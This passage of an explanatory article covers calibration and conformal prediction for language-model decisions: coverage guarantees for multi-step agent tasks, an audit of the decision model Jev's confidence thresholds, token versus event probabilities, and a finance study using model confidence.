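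The guarantee is also an average over all cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies the method to debates between language models, notes that coverage can be lower for a particular subgroup. With a 90% guarantee for all parcels, coverage could be only 70% for international ones.

Zeng and colleagues used conformal prediction with a target coverage of 95%. Their small model's sets included the labelled option in 97.1% of test cases and averaged 1.515 options. A version that saw the question but not the state of the project had nearly the same coverage, 96.7%, but its sets averaged 3.557 options. Better probabilities mainly made the sets smaller, as the theory predicts.

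The 97.1% was measured on the test cases, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them because the labelled cases came from two research fields and the test cases from another. Each kind of decision also had only 20 to 29 labelled cases, so at a target of 95% the rank in step 2 is always the last one. Each threshold therefore depends on the single labelled case where the model gave the right option the lowest probability.

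### Sequences of dependent actions

Applying the method separately to each step of a task weakens the guarantee. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of missing the right option, the chance of at least one miss can be as high as 50%, the sum of the error rates. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) builds on this bound because it holds however the steps depend on each other. Keeping the total at 5% requires 99.5% coverage at each step. That takes at least 199 labelled cases per step, because with fewer cases the set has to include every option.

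Even then, the guarantee for each step assumes that the labelled cases resemble those the agent will meet. An agent's earlier actions determine which cases it meets later, so labelled cases from the first step are a poor guide to the fifth.

Ren and colleagues avoid both problems by treating a whole task as one case. They score each task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's score uses 0.4. They calculate one threshold from these scores and apply it at every step. All the right options pass this threshold exactly when the least probable one does, so the guarantee covers the entire task, and the steps don't have to be independent.

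The labelled tasks assume that every earlier step was right, which matches real use until the first mistake. After that, the task counts as a failure anyway.

The method worked on a robot that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. With a target of 75%, the robot's plans were right in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials, because a single doubtful step was enough to trigger a request. Labelling 400 tasks took about four hours.

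Whole tasks must still come from the same source as the labelled tasks, which is hard to ensure in normal use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change: users adapt to earlier replies, the documents the system retrieves are updated, tools create feedback loops, and developers replace the model.

An agent's stopping rule can also undermine the guarantee. In *From Debate to Decision*, the guarantee holds for any round of debate chosen in advance, but not if the debate stops as soon as one option is left. The same would apply to an agent that keeps gathering information until only one option remains.

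### How well decision models keep their promise

Calibration is a main selling point of typed decision models. According to *Typed Decision Models*, the company TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026. It describes a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions but publishes no results on public benchmarks.

The October 2026 audit compared Jev 1.13 with five versions of Laya, mainly on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant. For each request, the models chose among five possible intentions. On 1,000 requests per language, Jev was right 94.7% of the time in Portuguese and 96.2% in English, with an ECE of about 0.02 in both. The versions of Laya that weren't fine-tuned on these requests had an ECE between 0.05 and 0.23, which temperature scaling reduced to between 0.02 and 0.05.

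TypeSafe states that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should always occur. Taken literally, this is false, since eight of the 1,508 answers to which Jev gave 1.00 were wrong. But Jev rounds its scores, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up, and eight errors are compatible with that. On these requests, a score of 1.00 is reliable enough for a threshold of 0.99 but not for one of 0.999.

Jev was less well calibrated on other subjects:

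| Task | Options | Jev's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Intention of a request, English | 5 | 0.019 |
| Intention of a request, Portuguese | 5 | 0.020 |
| Category of a news headline | 5 | 0.076 |
| Real or fake news, Portuguese | 2 | 0.087 |
| Fact-checker's rating of a political claim | 6 | 0.162 |
| Mood of a financial tweet | 3 | 0.171 |

Other evaluations also give mixed results. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) pooled 279,925 answers from 22 datasets and found an ECE of 0.028, but Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22. *General Decision Models* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.053 on a benchmark of 11,257 decisions and found the strongest decision models better calibrated than every generative language model it tested.

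The audit then examined the guarantee a company would want for automatic refunds, a minimum accuracy among the cases the model decides alone. The obvious method is to use the lowest threshold at which accuracy on labelled cases reaches the target. The true accuracy at that threshold is close to the target, so accuracy on new cases falls short about half the time.

Learn then Test is a stricter method. It starts from the highest threshold and works down, and it keeps a threshold only if a true accuracy below the target would have at most a 5% chance of producing as many right answers as were observed. Even with no errors, it needs at least 59 accepted cases for a 95% target and 299 for a 99% target.

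The audit drew thousands of samples of labelled cases and counted how often each method's threshold missed the target. The obvious method missed it in more than 5% of samples in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test did so in none. However, Learn then Test automates fewer decisions. For Jev in Portuguese with a target of 99%, the obvious method automated 848 of 1,000 decisions and missed the target in 39% of samples. Learn then Test automated 338 on average and missed it in 1.4%.

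This protection disappears when the cases change. With a threshold chosen on English requests and a target of 95%, Jev met the target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of MASSIVE, even though its ECE was at most 0.03 in all of them. It missed so often because accuracy among the accepted English requests was 96.2%, only 1.2 percentage points above the target. Jev missed the target in every language where its accuracy fell by at least that much. Typos and other noise had a similar effect. When the audit added them to English requests, Jev's accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but the share of samples that missed the 95% target rose from zero to 75%.

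A company can reduce this risk by labelling a steady sample of recent decisions and choosing the threshold again at regular intervals. In a simulation with Laya where new topics appeared midway, accuracy was below 95% in 94% of the later periods when the threshold stayed fixed, and in 37% of them when Learn then Test was repeated every period. Repeating Learn then Test used 302 labels per 1,000 decisions.

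For some tasks, no confidence threshold works. On the political claims, Jev was right on 45% of its 20 most confident answers, and no method accepted any case at a target of 90%. Conformal sets reached about 90% coverage, but they contained 3.9 to 4.6 of the six possible ratings on average, so the reader still has to choose among most of them.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

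A company might also want the probability of a future event, such as a customer disputing a decision. Suppose this probability is 60%. If a model is asked "Will the customer dispute it?" and answers "yes", its confidence should be 0.60 if it is calibrated, because that answer is right 60% of the time. If it is asked "Is a dispute more likely than not?", it can answer "yes" with a justified confidence of 0.95. A company deciding how much money to set aside for disputes needs the 0.60, because the 0.95 is only the model's confidence that the probability of a dispute is above 50%.

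A token probability may equal neither number. In a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Wagner and Abend distinguish three things it could represent: how often people write a text, how a good answerer should respond, and how often an event occurs. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often it follows in real text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, as long as it is the most common continuation.

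They argue that the probability of an answer matches the probability of an event only if the model estimates the event's probability correctly and chooses its answers at random in proportion to that estimate. Training for accuracy discourages this kind of random choice, as the coin example in the first section showed.

The paper concedes that the written probabilities it recommends instead are often poorly calibrated, but treats this as a weakness of current models that training can fix. The May 2026 version makes an exception for models trained specifically as probability estimators, which seems to cover Jev and Laya. The abstract in the conference listing, labelled *Position*, omits this exception and calls written probabilities "the only theoretically sound method".

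Scenarios with known odds show how large the difference can be. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten prompts such as "Flip a coin", five times each, and then repeated them with words like "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the outcome it wrote, first for the plain prompt and then for the explicit one.

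| Prompt | True probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.999 | 1.00 / 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.59 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0.99 |

Every answer was a possible outcome, and both models always wrote "heads" and "4". Naming the distribution in the prompt sometimes moved the probabilities further from the true odds. The prompts asked for an outcome, not its probability, so the models may well be able to state that a fair coin lands heads half the time. But software that treated 0.999 as the chance of heads would be badly wrong.

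### Entropy-based confidence in finance

Token probabilities can still be useful for predicting real events. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) asked GPT-4o whether each of 100,000 news items was good or bad for a company's share price. They calculated a score they call inner confidence from the entropy of the two answers' probabilities, and compared the answers with the share's movement that day. The most confident fifth of the answers were right 64.7% of the time, and the least confident fifth about 51%.

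They also simulated trading on overnight news, buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. Trading on all the answers gave a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 4.24. Trading only on answers above a confidence threshold, set from earlier data, raised it to 5.15. Trades based on answers below the threshold had returns indistinguishable from zero. The extra returns came mainly from bets against shares, and the strategy did best with small and rarely traded companies, where real trading costs could consume much of the gain.

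The study uses inner confidence only to rank predictions. Chen and colleagues warn that it is not literally a probability, since the values are often close to 0 or 1 and even the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 can be informative. The most confident fifth of predictions were right 64.7% of the time. If a right action gained 1 and a wrong one lost 9, a rule that treated 0.99 as a 99% chance of being right would fail, because acting on that fifth would lose 2.5 per action on average. Trading can make money at 64.7% accuracy because gains and losses are similar in size, which puts the threshold for acting near 0.5.

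The finance study and the position paper therefore agree about the scores. Wagner and Abend's argument describes a perfect answerer, which would give every chosen answer a probability of 1, so the probabilities could not be used to rank the answers. Real models are imperfect and give their chosen answers different probabilities, which a trader can use to judge which answers to trust.

Wagner and Abend prefer stated probabilities as the alternative, but Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence did not improve the trading results. It was also biased: for the same news item, the model stated a confidence 0.034 higher on average after answering "positive" than after answering "negative". However, the model stated its confidence after choosing an answer. Wagner and Abend propose asking for the probability of the event itself, here the chance that the price will rise, which does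 not require the model to choose an answer first. Chen and colleagues did not test this approach.
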